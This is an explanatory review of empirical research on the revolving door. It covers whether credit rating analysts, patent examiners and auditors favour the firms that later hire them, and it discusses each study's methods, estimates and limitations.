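The monitoring team does not seem to explain the result either. Kempf repeated the test using investors' actual losses, which Moody's staff could not influence. The estimates were similar in size, though the sample was much smaller and the evidence was convincing only for losses over five years.

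Kempf found only a weak tendency for analysts who left Moody's for other kinds of employer to be unusually accurate. This is evidence against the explanation that accurate analysts left because Moody's failed to reward them, since those who went to other kinds of employer should then have been unusually accurate too.

### How accuracy responded to job prospects

Analysts whom banks later hired may have been more accurate because they were more able, not because they wanted a bank job. deHaan and colleagues could not fully separate ability from effort among SEC lawyers, most of whom appeared in only one case. Moody's analysts rated many deals, so Kempf could use fixed effects to hold each analyst's ability constant. She then tested whether an analyst became more accurate when the chance of a bank job rose.

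Her 2017 draft sets out why this should happen. An analyst works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals what she expects to gain from it:

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU

Here C′(e) is the added burden of slightly more effort, p′(e) is how much that effort raises her chance of a bank job, and ΔEU is how much better off the job would make her. Extra effort raises her chance most when that chance is about one in two, and raises it little when she is almost certain to fail or succeed. Analysts' average chance is 7 per cent, so better prospects should bring them closer to the point where effort raises it most.

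To test this, Kempf looked for times when an investment bank began to underwrite a type of product that was new to it. If a bank entered the market for student loan products but not car loan products, the analysts who rated student loan products would have better job prospects, and those who rated car loan products would serve as a comparison. She found 18 such entries, and departures to banks rose after them.

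Before a bank entered, the two groups of analysts were about equally accurate. In the half-year when the bank entered and the one after it, the affected analysts became about one notch more accurate relative to the others. The improvement came from analysts whose education and experience made a move to a bank more likely, while those who were unlikely to move showed no significant change. If the products had just become easier to rate, everyone who rated them should have improved.

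The published version adds a second test based on the departures of an analyst's colleagues. In an article about that version, Kempf explains that she considered only colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year and rated different types of product. When several of these colleagues leave for banks, the analyst becomes more likely to leave too, perhaps because she now knows people there. But their departures should not directly affect how easy her own deals are to rate.

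A colleague's departure could also leave a vacancy at Moody's, and the analyst might work harder to win a promotion, but Kempf found that promotion among these analysts was not clearly related to accuracy. A boom in finance is a more serious difficulty, because it could both draw many colleagues to banks and change the deals that everyone was rating.

In the published version, accuracy improved by an estimated 38 per cent under one method and 44 per cent under the other when the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation. This is good evidence for the human capital hypothesis. It is stronger than evidence that analysts who left had been tough raters, because it shows the same people doing better work when a bank job became more likely. The statistical uncertainty around each estimate may be wider than the gap between them.

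### Favours to a particular bank

Kempf also tested whether optimism helped an analyst get a job. She measured optimism by comparing Moody's rating of each tranche with the average rating from the two other big agencies, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, a benchmark similar to that of Cornaggia and colleagues. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chance of getting a bank job in general. But when an analyst was optimistic about a bank's deal, that bank was more likely to hire the analyst soon afterwards.

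Accuracy mattered only about half as much to a bank whose deal the analyst had just rated as it did to other banks. Even to that bank, it mattered about four times as much as optimism.

An earlier draft, Kempf (2016), shows that analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues overall, especially on complex deals and as their departure approached. In their last year, however, they were less accurate than their colleagues on deals underwritten by their future employer.

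Kempf, who studied securitized products, and Cornaggia and colleagues, who studied company bonds, agree that analysts favour the organization that later hires them. Their conclusions sound different because Kempf also looked at everything else the analysts rated.

Kempf suggests that the same distinction explains much of the disagreement in the wider research. Studies that count any move to industry, such as those of SEC lawyers and bank regulators, tend to find that the revolving door improves performance. Studies of people who had dealt directly with their future employer tend to find favouritism. Both results fit the prediction that assessors are lenient towards one likely employer and show their skill to the rest.

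How much the favouritism mattered is harder to judge. Kempf considers it a minor problem because only 14 of the 66 analysts who joined leading banks had rated a deal for their future employer in their last year at Moody's. Deals underwritten by future employers made up less than 10 per cent of the securities these analysts rated. But the average deal in her sample was worth about $540 million, so even an uncommon favour could be expensive for investors.

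She also concludes that the revolving door was probably not a major cause of the bad ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Her comparison between colleagues cannot establish this by itself because it would miss any leniency they all shared, an objection POGO raised in the case of SEC lawyers. The leading banks underwrote 88 per cent of the securities in the sample, so an analyst who did not know which of them might hire her had a reason to please them all.

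The tests of job prospects provide a better defence. If the hope of a bank job had made analysts lenient towards every bank, their ratings should have become less accurate when such jobs became easier to get, but they became more accurate. Kempf also points to other explanations for the bad ratings, which don't require an analyst to want a new job. Agencies depended on issuers for their income, and issuers could approach several agencies and choose the most generous one.

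### What former analysts do for issuers

The skill that makes an analyst accurate may also have a less welcome use at a bank, since someone who knows how an agency judges a deal can help design one that gets a high rating. Kempf mentions structuring deals as a task for which banks might value rating experience, but her measure of accuracy covers only the analyst's time at Moody's.

In *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities*, Jiang, Wang and Wang (2018) used LinkedIn to find former rating analysts with experience of securitized products who now worked for issuers. The more of them an issuer employed, the more likely its new products were to have inflated ratings. They judged inflation by comparing later downgrades among products that had started with similar ratings. The link was stronger for complex deals and for more senior former analysts.

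Big issuers employ more people, including former analysts, and may also sell riskier products. The researchers therefore adjusted for each issuer's market share and, in further checks, for its number of deals and employees. The link remained, but they could not see which former analysts had worked on which deals. An issuer that planned to push for high ratings might also have hired former analysts as part of that plan.

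Jiang and colleagues take the results for complex deals and senior analysts as a sign that expertise plays a role. This is plausible, because a complex deal offers more ways to satisfy an agency's methods without reducing the risk. But influence could produce the same results, because senior analysts have more friends at their old agency, and its staff have more room for judgment when a deal is complex.

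Investors did not see through the inflated ratings, at least for products with the top rating. If the analysts' expertise caused the inflation, the skills behind the human capital hypothesis may do harm as well as good. The prospect of a bank job may lead an analyst to develop skills that improve the ratings she gives at the agency, and she may later use the same skills at the bank to get ratings that are too high. No study has compared the gain before the move with the loss after it.

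### Narrow and broad bans

Kempf argues that restrictions on analysts' later jobs should target favouritism without removing the incentive to be accurate. A broad ban would stop analysts from joining any bank that underwrites deals their agency rates. A narrow ban would cover only banks whose deals the analyst had recently rated. She expects the broad ban to reduce effort more because it would close off far more jobs.

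By her figures, a broad ban would have affected the 27 per cent of analysts who joined leading banks. A narrow ban would have affected about 6 per cent if it covered only banks the analyst had rated in the previous year, and about 13 per cent if it covered every bank the analyst had ever rated. These shares assume that no analyst would have changed plans because of the ban.

There is a strong case for a narrow ban to protect ratings issued before an analyst moves. She would have no reason to favour a bank that could not hire her, and she could still impress other banks with good work. But she might get round a one-year limit by doing the favour earlier, or by arranging to stop rating the bank's deals a year before she planned to leave. A narrow ban would also do little about the rating inflation that Jiang and colleagues found, since a former analyst can help a bank whose deals she never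 rated.

An agency could also replace some of the lost incentive by paying analysts for accuracy. Kempf reports that rating agencies used very little performance pay, particularly for junior staff. Her warning about restrictions applies only if the rest of analysts' pay stays the same. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model suggests that an agency would be more willing to pay for skill if fewer analysts left.

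Kempf found that from 2010 to 2012, after Dodd-Frank, analysts who went to banks were no longer more accurate than their colleagues. She suggests that the new rules, or the stigma attached to such moves, may have reduced the incentive to do well. But the evidence is weak, because banks issued so few securitized products in those years that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

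The balance may also differ for public officials. A ProMarket article on an earlier draft reports Kempf's view that her findings apply best where outsiders can see an individual's work, personal reputation matters and the hiring industry needs a high level of skill. Outsiders can see an analyst's work in a published rating with the analyst's name on it much more easily than they can see an examiner's work in a confidential bank examination.

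### What a second rating can reveal

Comparing analysts who leave with those who stay means averaging over all of each analyst's work, which can hide a favour to one firm. Comparing how an analyst rated her future employer with how she rated other borrowers can reveal the favour, and a second agency's rating of that employer helps show whether it had become safer.

This design requires records that many assessors do not produce. An analyst must judge enough organizations for unusual treatment of one to be noticeable, and someone else must judge the same organizations independently. Two agencies can rate the same bond on the same day, but the SEC usually settles a case once, so there is no settlement by another team of lawyers to compare it with.

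## Patent examiners and the law firms that later hire them

In the July 2024 revision of their study of just over one million patent applications, Tabakovic and Wollmann report that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. They compared how an examiner treated the firm that later hired her with how she treated other firms, and with how her colleagues treated that firm. This is possible because a large law firm files thousands of applications, and many different examiners decide them. Researchers cannot compare two opinions of the same application, as they can with credit ratings, because only one examiner decides each application.

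### How examiners get their cases

Applications are assigned to examiners nearly at random within an art unit. If examiners could choose their cases, this comparison would be misleading. An examiner who wanted to please a firm might pick its strongest applications and grant them all. Her grant rate for that firm would be high, but the public would lose nothing, because any colleague would have granted the same patents.

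Researchers still disagree about how randomly applications are assigned to examiners. In *Patent Examiner Specialization* (2018), Righi and Simcoe studied 2.7 million applications and found that examiners specialize in particular technologies even within an art unit. Supervisors have a lot of discretion over assignments. Some give the oldest application to whoever is free, while others look for an examiner who knows the subject. Righi and Simcoe also found that applicants, broad claims and valuable inventions were not spread randomly across examiners.

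Tabakovic and Wollmann rely on an earlier draft by Righi and Simcoe, who found no sign that certain examiners specialize in important or broad applications. In the later version, Righi and Simcoe still find no evidence that the most important or broadest applications go to specific examiners, and they attribute most of the uneven distribution of applications among examiners to technology. Examiners are therefore unlikely to be collecting easy cases, but specialization could still matter. For example, one examiner might handle most of her unit's applications for disk-drive arms, and one law firm might represent the best inventor of such arms. She would grant many of that firm's applications on their merits, and the firm may later hire her because she knows the subject.

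Tabakovic and Wollmann reply that examiners who leave after a few years have had less time to specialize. Righi and Simcoe also found that specialists grant fewer patents than other examiners, so specialization does not generally make an examiner look generous. The patent office has since automated more of the assignment process, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s Increased Automation of Patent Assignments is Good* (2022).

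An examiner must also have enough freedom to favour a firm. Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, an article by a firm of patent attorneys, objects that supervisors review examiners' work. But Tabakovic and Wollmann consider that review mostly a formality, partly because an examiner can submit a large batch of cases at the end of a reporting period, when the supervisor has no time to read them. In any case, effective review would reduce favouritism, so it cannot explain the difference Tabakovic and Wollmann found.

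### Extra patents for a future employer

Tabakovic and Wollmann matched the patent office's decisions from 2001 to 2015 with its public lists of people licensed to represent applicants. The lists give each person's employer, so archived copies show which firms former examiners joined. The researchers left out examiners with more than ten years' service and those who shared a name with a colleague. Examiners who later left to represent applicants decided 7 per cent of the applications in the sample. The office granted 63 per cent of all applications in the sample.

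Law firms differ greatly in how often they obtain patents. Finnegan Henderson hired 48 examiners, more than any other firm, but obtained patents for only 54 per cent of its applications. Harrity & Harrity hired 11 and obtained patents for 88 per cent. Firm fixed effects control for these differences, and examiner fixed effects control for each examiner's general leniency. The examiner control matters because examiners who left granted about 4.5 more patents per 100 applications than those who stayed, whichever firm had applied. With both controls, examiners still granted 8.5 more patents per 100 applications to their future employers. Without the examiner control, the figure was as high as 11.9.

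Suppose an examiner would normally grant 67 out of 100 applications, roughly the base rate behind Tabakovic and Wollmann's percentages. An increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent means 8 to 12 more patents, so she would grant 75 to 79 out of 100 applications from her future employer. The percentage depends on the base rate, so for a firm that normally obtained 50 patents per 100 applications, 8.5 more would be an increase of 17 per cent.

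Examiners seem to have judged very few applications from firms that later hired them. When Tabakovic and Wollmann drop all applications from examiners' future employers, their sample shrinks by only 171. If that is the full number, the estimate amounts to 15 to 20 extra patents in total. About 1,000 examiners left to represent applicants in this period, according to Chicago Booth's *Should we stop the revolving door*, so most of them cannot have judged any application in the sample from the firm that hired them. The estimate is too large to easily attribute to chance, but a few unusual examiners could noticeably affect it.

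Fixed effects also cannot control for an examiner's sincere preference for a particular firm. Someone who admires Google might grant its patents readily and then go to work there. But Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017), in *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, point out that law firms hire over 90 per cent of the examiners hired by private employers. An examiner is unlikely to have as strong a preference between the law firms Sughrue Mion and Fish & Richardson as between Google and Apple. A strong interest in one technology is also an unlikely explanation, because each art unit covers a narrow field.

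The large law firms that hire examiners might also file different kinds of applications from everyone else, so Tabakovic and Wollmann repeated the comparison using only firms that had hired at least one examiner. This removed about 70 per cent of the applications, but the estimates were still 7.6 to 11.3 extra patents per 100.

### Leniency toward firms that might have hired her

An examiner who wants to leave does not know which firms will have openings, so she has a reason to please several. Nobody recorded which firms each examiner had in mind, so Tabakovic and Wollmann inferred this from location, which surveys suggest matters most to people choosing between employers that offer similar work. If an examiner took a job in Chicago, for instance, she had probably considered other Chicago firms too.

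One study excluded applications from firms that later hired the examiner and looked at nearby firms instead. Examiners granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. At a base rate of 67 grants per 100 applications, that is 4 to 7 extra patents per 100. The increase was smaller for firms elsewhere in the same city.

An examiner's good opinion of her future employer cannot explain this result, because she did not join these firms. Her taste in inventions could explain it only if she preferred those from one neighbourhood, even though her art unit handles only one narrow technology. The test also uses more cases than the 171 that came from future employers.

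Personal contact is another possible explanation. Almost half of the examiners who left took jobs in the Washington area, close to the patent office, where lawyers can easily visit an examiner to discuss an application. City fixed effects remove any advantage that Washington firms have with all examiners, but some examiners may respond particularly well to such meetings and later join a firm nearby. Tabakovic and Wollmann could not check this because they had no records of the meetings.

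### Hiring booms and recessions

If examiners are lenient because they want a job, they should be more lenient when firms are hiring. Law firms hired three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad years such as 2009. Tabakovic and Wollmann's year-by-year estimates of the favour to future employers averaged 16 extra patents per 100 applications in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in years of weak growth. They had written in a 2018 article that the leniency "disappears" in recessions, but these later estimates show only that it shrinks.

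This result counts against personal taste as an explanation, because a lasting fondness for a firm should not rise and fall with the job market. But if there were only 171 applications from future employers, each year's estimate is based on about 11 of them. The pattern could also arise if firms in a boom recruited examiners who had recently been generous to them without thinking about a job. That would not explain why examiners were also more generous to nearby firms in boom years, and the link with hiring was clearer for nearby firms than for future employers.

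### Where the examiner went to university

Tabakovic and Wollmann also used the location of an examiner's university as a sign of where she would like to work, since she had studied there before seeing any applications. They left out law schools because many examiners study law in Washington while working at the patent office. Examiners who left tended to join firms near their old universities, and while they were still examiners they had granted more patents to firms in those places.

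Using the location of the examiner's university helps rule out the possibility that a firm's good applications made her want to work for the firm, because the applications cannot have influenced where she had already studied. Among examiners who stayed at the patent office, the distance between the firm and the examiner's university made no difference to the grant rate. If examiners simply liked to support businesses from their home region, those who stayed should have done so too.

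Research on credit analysts suggests caution in attributing lenient assessments to career incentives. The Chicago Booth article describes a study by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen of analysts who rated bonds issued by states and cities. The analysts gave higher ratings to issuers from the state where they grew up, and those who had moved away were more generous than those who still lived there. Kimberly Cornaggia attributes this to happy memories of home, not to hopes of a job.

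Most patent examiners work in Virginia, so an examiner from California is in the same position as an analyst who has moved away from home. The most homesick examiners may be the most likely both to favour Californian firms and to move back. Examiners who leave would then have been more lenient towards those firms than the neutral examiners who stay, even if nobody was trying to win a job. However, homesickness would not easily explain why leniency increases when firms are hiring.

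### Broader patents

A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean that a firm gets more protection. Almost any application can end in a patent if the applicant narrows the claims enough. An examiner who works well with a particular firm might persuade it to accept narrow patents where other firms would have given up, and so grant it more patents without being lenient.

Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how much examination narrowed each patent by comparing the claims in the application with those in the final patent. A claim usually becomes narrower as it gets longer. For example, a claim to "a chair with three steel legs and a folding back" covers far fewer chairs than a claim to "a chair". On average, examination added about 65 words to the shortest independent claim (one that does not depend on another claim). When the firm later hired the examiner, examination added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer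 words. These firms therefore received broader patents as well as more of them.

They also kept between 0.4 and 1.4 more independent claims per patent, but this result is less reliable. The estimate falls from 1.4 to 0.4 when the researchers limit the influence of extreme values, and the data contain errors they could not correct. The main paper gives the average number of claims removed as 2.1. The appendix by Tabakovic and Wollmann gives an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 2.07, so the main paper probably quoted the standard deviation as the average.

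Well-written applications may also need fewer changes. Firm fixed effects control for a firm's consistently good applications, but not for the possibility that its best ones happened to go to a particular examiner.

### Fewer citations

If an examiner granted a firm more patents because its applications were unusually good, later inventors should cite those patents at least as often as others. If she lowered her standards, those patents should receive fewer citations on average. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations. The average patent in their sample had 11.6 citations, so a patent granted to a future employer would have about nine.

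This is evidence against the idea that examiners had correctly recognized a firm's strengths. It also makes the disk-drive example less convincing, since patents that an expert granted to a leading inventor on their merits should not have been cited less.

But the drop is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. In the earlier example, the examiner grants 67 patents she would have granted anyway and 8 to 12 more because she is lenient. The extra patents make up 11 to 15 per cent of the total, so even if nobody ever cited them, the average number of citations would fall by only that much. Either these firms' other patents were also less cited than usual, or the estimate is too high. The second is quite possible, because the estimate's range of statistical uncertainty includes a drop of only a few per cent.

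The table gives the range of estimates for each group of firms.

| Firm that filed the application | Extra patents per 100 applications | Fewer words added to the shortest claim | Fewer citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 | 11.5 to 13.9 | 21 to 27% |
| Same ZIP code as the later employer | 4.2 to 7.5 | 4.7 to 8.5 | 6 to 8% |
| Same city, different ZIP code | 1.0 to 3.4 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 6 to 11% |

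Most of the estimates get smaller with distance from the eventual employer, as expected if examiners favour the firms they most want to join. The citation estimates are an exception, and the 6 to 8 per cent drop for firms in the same ZIP code could easily be due to chance.

### Motive and harm

Tabakovic and Wollmann conclude that their results indicate regulatory capture, but they infer the motive from the pattern of decisions. The data contain no evidence that an examiner and a firm discussed a job in return for a patent. An explicit deal, a tacit understanding and a habit of not annoying possible employers would all produce the same figures.

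In a brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann argue that a law firm might still want to hire an examiner with low standards, because leniency need not hide her ability. Firms can read her decisions on everyone's applications, and she can show in writing that she understands an invention's weaknesses before granting the patent anyway. They add that leniency may not be the main reason firms hire examiners, since experience at the patent office is itself valuable to a law firm.

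Patent examiners can impress employers without being tough, whereas SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had tougher records than their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that toughness may show a lawyer's talent in a lawsuit, where the two sides are opponents. An examiner who rejects a good application mostly causes the law firm trouble with its client, which may explain the difference.

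Examiners who leave also seem to do good work. The patents they granted received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except for patents granted to future and prospective employers. Kempf found a similar combination of accuracy and favouritism among credit analysts. The higher citation rate for patent examiners could, however, be a selection effect, because abler examiners may be more likely to leave.

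Some of the extra patents may have been deserved. In the interview *How well does patent screening work*, the economist Mark Schankerman describes research which found that about a third of abandoned applications contained at least one valid claim. A more lenient examiner would have let some of these through. But favouritism would still be unfair to other applicants. Tabakovic and Wollmann calculate that a firm's chance of getting a patent is about a quarter higher with an examiner it will later hire than with one who will not leave to work at such a firm. An applicant with an equally good invention but a different law firm doesn't get that advantage.

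Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend restricting examiners' later jobs. They cannot tell from their data whether a ban would reduce favouritism enough to make up for any able people it might deter or effort it might discourage. They also doubt that hiding examiners' names from law firms would work, because the two sides have to communicate so often. Wollmann told Chicago Booth that he generally supports efforts to slow the revolving door, but he accepts that the government needs to recruit outsiders.

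### Publication and replication

*Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper "new and impressive". *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites it as evidence consistent with capture but argues that the revolving door's effects differ between agencies.

The main findings have also changed little between versions. The 2017 draft reported 13 to 16 per cent more patents for future employers and 18 to 21 per cent fewer citations. But the 2024 revision is still a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and no journal version appears to exist. A June 2026 list of works citing Tabakovic and Wollmann includes research on related subjects, such as which examiners leave or are promoted, but no evident replication.

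The patent office's decisions and its lists of licensed representatives are public, so other researchers could repeat the study. They could also add the decisions and job moves since 2015, which would help show whether the result depends on a small number of examiners.

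## Auditors who join their clients

A company's finance staff prepare its accounts, and an outside audit firm checks them. The auditors get to know the client's systems and people, which makes them attractive recruits. *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2002) cites a 1978 survey by Imhoff of 258 professionals who had resigned from their audit firms within a one-year period. Fifty-three had joined a client of their old firm, and 42 of those, or about one in six of everyone surveyed, had worked on that client's audit.

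When an auditor becomes a client's chief financial officer (CFO), her old firm continues to audit the accounts she now prepares. Her move may therefore harm later audits as well as the ones she worked on before leaving. Most of the research on these moves is about the later audits, whereas the studies of patent examiners and rating analysts are mostly about what assessors did before they left.

### Leniency, deference and knowledge

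In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, which then wrote independence rules for American auditors, identified three ways an auditor's move to a client could weaken an audit. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *ISB Issues Employment Standard* (2000), the board considered a firm's independence impaired unless the firm had safeguards in place. The board's standard still appears among the interim rules on the PCAOB's *Ethics & Independence* page.

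One danger is that auditors will be lenient with a client they hope to join. Geiger and colleagues mention a senior audit manager at PricewaterhouseCoopers who asked for the CFO's job at the software company MicroStrategy while still working on its audit, which broke the profession's ethics rules. They also mention HIH, an Australian insurer that collapsed in 2001. An official inquiry heard that its CFO had been a partner involved in its audit, and that he received shares worth about a million dollars for joining. Such a payment could reward past favours, but a company might also offer it to any CFO it badly wanted.

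After an auditor joins a client, the danger is that her former colleagues, who now check her work, will defer to her. Even if they don't mean to do her a favour, they may decide that her company's accounts need less checking because they believe she is careful.

The former auditor also knows how the firm tests accounts. Suppose the auditors check every invoice above $50,000 but only a few of the smaller ones. A finance chief who knows this could hide a false sale of $200,000 by splitting it into five invoices of $40,000. Her old colleagues could miss it even if they were sceptical. KPMG later hired audit inspectors who had similar inside knowledge of how its own regulator worked. According to a summary from the Smith School of Business, researchers have studied auditors' behaviour much more closely than that of the people they audit, so knowledge is the least understood of these dangers.

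The timing of any harm can help distinguish leniency from deference and knowledge. Leniency should show up in the accounts for the year or two before the auditor leaves. Deference and knowledge should affect the accounts she prepares afterwards, and both should fade as her old colleagues move on and the firm changes its methods. Because they fade together, company records are rarely enough to separate the two.

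### Abnormal accruals

Nobody can observe most of the errors that auditors let through, so researchers often look for unusual *accruals*, the differences between a company's reported profit and the cash it received. A company that delivers goods in December and gets paid in February counts the sale in December's profit, and the unpaid bill is an accrual. Many accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and an optimistic estimate raises profit without bringing in cash.

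An *abnormal accrual* is the part that ordinary business activity doesn't explain. Most of the studies of former auditors use a version of a model that Jones published in 1991. For accruals that involve short-term items, such as stock and unpaid bills, Geiger and colleagues predict the normal level as

expected accruals ÷ A = a ÷ A + b × (ΔS − ΔR) ÷ A

Here A is the company's total assets a year earlier, ΔS is the increase in its sales, and ΔR is the increase in what customers owe it. The researchers estimate a and b from other companies in the same industry.

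Suppose a company started the year with assets of $100 million, its sales rose by $25 million and its customers' unpaid bills rose by $5 million. If a is $1 million and b is 0.2, its expected accruals are 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 5 per cent of assets. Its inventory also grew by $7 million and its unpaid bills to suppliers by $4 million, so its actual accruals were 5 + 7 − 4, or $8 million. That is 8 per cent of assets, so its abnormal accruals were 3 per cent, or $3 million.

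An abnormal accrual is only grounds for suspicion. The company may have counted some of next year's sales early, but it may also have stocked up honestly for a new product. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh found in *The effects of firm growth* that models for detecting abnormal accruals raise too many false alarms in quarterly accounts when a sample contains many fast-growing companies.

Researchers must also decide whether to keep the plus or minus sign on abnormal accruals. If one company has an abnormal accrual of plus 3 per cent and another has one of minus 3 per cent, the signed average is zero and the unsigned average is 3 per cent. The signed figure shows whether companies inflated their profits. The unsigned figure also picks up companies that held profit back in a good year to use in a bad one, but it includes more unusual accruals with honest causes.

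### Former partners and larger accruals

Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors looked worse than others in 1998 and 1999, with larger signed and unsigned abnormal accruals. The result held when Menon and Williams compared each company with one that had performed similarly, so unusually good or bad years don't seem to explain it.

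Menon and Williams also found that more of these companies than expected narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts, and fewer narrowly missed them. A finance chief whose company's profit is slightly below the forecast has a strong reason to revise an accounting estimate, and a friendly auditor might let her. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the Jones model. But companies can also meet forecasts by persuading analysts to lower them, and a former partner may be good at that.

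Neither result shows that the former partner caused the difference. A company that already used aggressive accounting might recruit someone who knew how to defend it to the auditors. Matching companies by performance doesn't rule this out, since two equally profitable companies can differ in how aggressive their accounting is.

### A draft and a published paper that disagree

In December 2002 Geiger sent the SEC a draft of his study with North and O'Connell, and wrote in an accompanying letter that its findings supported a restriction on companies hiring from their own audit firms. The draft covered 116 companies on the New York and American stock exchanges that had hired a manager or partner directly from their audit firm as a senior finance executive between 1989 and 1999. The researchers compared these companies with 116 similar ones that had hired someone from outside auditing and 73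 that had hired from a different audit firm.

The table gives the average unsigned abnormal accruals on short-term items, as a percentage of assets. (The draft prints one figure for the year before the hire as 1.0, but the difference reported beside it implies 10.0.)

| Where the new executive came from | Year before the hire | Year of the hire | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit firm | 10.0 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
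| Outside auditing | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| A different audit firm | 9.7 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

In the year of the hire, accruals were clearly larger at companies that had recruited from their own auditor. Comparing these companies with those that recruited from other audit firms is especially helpful, because those recruits had similar training but no former colleagues on the audit. There was almost no gap in the year before the hire, which is evidence against auditors being lenient with a client before leaving to join it.

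The gap opened because accruals fell in both comparison groups but barely changed at the companies that had recruited from their own auditor. By the following year, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It is odd that the effect lasted only a year if deference or inside knowledge was responsible, because the executive would still have known most of the audit team.

An honest clean-up could produce the same pattern if a former auditor knew which of the client's estimates were doubtful and corrected them all in her first year. Fast growth at a few companies may also have contributed. Sales at the companies that hired from their own auditor rose on average by 35 per cent of the previous year's assets, compared with 24 per cent at the matched companies, although the median company in the first group grew more slowly.

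When the study appeared in a journal just over two years later, its conclusion had reversed. In *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*, Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) reported that accruals had increased no more at companies that hired from their auditor than in three comparison groups, before or after the hire. The comparison groups now included companies that had kept their finance executives. Geiger and colleagues wrote that the results generally did not support regulators' concerns.

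The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two versions treated the direction of accruals, and changes in them, differently. The journal version tested whether accruals rose. In the draft, abnormal accruals at companies that hired from their auditor were negative about as often as positive, averaged close to zero, and hardly changed in size from one year to the next. The 2005 result is therefore fairly good evidence that these executives did not generally inflate profits in their first years. It is weaker evidence that they did not manipulate the accounts at all, since an executive who shifts profit from good years to bad ones would not raise the average.

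### Clean opinions

The main product of an audit is the auditor's published opinion on the accounts. An opinion is "clean" if the auditor expresses no reservations, for example about whether the company can stay in business. *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies were more likely to receive a clean opinion if one of their executives had once worked for the audit firm.

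In 71.3 per cent of these cases, an auditor had gone to work for a client. In the rest, the company hired an executive's old firm as its auditor after she had joined. Companies in both groups received more clean opinions. An executive in the second group could not have gone easy on the company to win her job, because she had not been auditing it before she joined. Deference or inside knowledge could explain her company's clean opinions.

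One less worrying explanation is that auditors, having seen a client's books, may accept a job there only if they trust them, so the company deserves its clean opinion. This explanation fits less well when a company hired an executive's old audit firm after the executive joined. A company that expects trouble with its current auditor might switch to that firm in the hope of kinder treatment. The problem would then be the choice of auditor rather than any change in how people behaved.

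Lennox also found that, after a clean opinion, executives with a tie to the auditor were less likely to leave their jobs than other executives. He takes this as a sign that companies value the tie more after a clean opinion. Alternatively, executives who used to be auditors may be better at their jobs, which would help them both earn clean opinions and stay.

### What investors thought of these hires

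If shareholders expect a former auditor to damage a company's accounts, the company's share price should fall when it announces the appointment. Geiger, Lennox and North (2007), in *The hiring of accounting and finance officers from audit firms*, measured share price changes over the three days around such announcements, adjusted for the wider market's movement. The main figures come from HKUST (2011), the Hong Kong university where Lennox worked. Of 3,176 accounting and finance officers hired between January 1985 and July 2002, 193 came directly from the hiring company's own audit firm. Shares in the companies that hired these 193 rose by 1.2 per cent on average, compared with 0.2 per cent across the whole sample. The rise was 2.2 per cent at smaller companies.

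Small companies may gain most because they find it hard to attract good finance staff, and an auditor's decision to join one may reassure investors that the accounts are sound. But a rising share price does not show that an appointment improves the accuracy of the accounts, because current shareholders can gain from inflated profits if they sell before anyone finds out. When European bank supervisors appointed someone who had worked at a bank they oversaw, that bank's shares rose too, possibly because investors expected favours.

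Lenders have less to gain from flattering accounts and appear more suspicious. In a 1981 study by Firth, which Geiger, North and O'Connell describe, bankers made less favourable lending decisions about a company whose finance director had previously run its audit for ten years.

Geiger, Lennox and North looked for signs of worse accounts after the hires. Abnormal accruals were similar whether or not the officer came from the company's auditor. The SEC took published action over seriously misleading accounts at 0.5 per cent of the companies that had hired from their auditor, compared with 3.1 per cent of the others. HKUST calls this "strong evidence" that the hires did no harm. But the 0.5 per cent is one company out of 193, and at the other companies' rate there would have been about six. A gap of that size would seldom arise by chance, but two or three undetected cases would close much of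 it, and people who know how to pass an audit may be harder for the SEC to catch.

### Former partners on the audit committee

A company's audit committee is the group of directors who oversee its financial reporting and its dealings with the auditor. A former partner of the audit firm who sits on the committee does not prepare the accounts, and her reputation suffers if they turn out to be wrong. She also has the experience to question the managers and the auditors.

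A former audit partner who sits on a client's audit committee may still be loyal to her old firm. The committee must approve any consulting work the company buys from its auditor, and this income may make the auditor reluctant to offend the company. Naiker, Sharma and Sharma (2013), in *Do former audit firm partners on audit committees procure greater nonaudit services*, describe the concern that a former partner might approve such work for her old firm too readily. Partly in response to this concern, the SEC approved a three-year wait before former partners can join these committees.

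Two of the three researchers had already studied whether such directors were associated with weaker internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. Companies with a former audit partner on the committee reported fewer control deficiencies, whether the partner came from their current auditor or another firm. Because the association held for both groups, accounting expertise explains it better than a special tie to the auditor.

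The researchers checked whether fewer deficiencies were reported because the committee had helped managers hide them. They found no sign of this in the situations where concealment seemed most likely. Accounting Today's *Audit committees not compromised by Big Four alumni says study* reports further reassuring results from later research by Thomas Omer, Marjorie Shelley and colleagues. Companies whose committee included a former partner of their own auditor were 21 per cent less likely to misstate their results and 26 per cent less likely to be late in reporting serious weaknesses in their controls. If 10 in 100 other companies misstated their results, about 8 in 100 companies with a former partner on the committee would.

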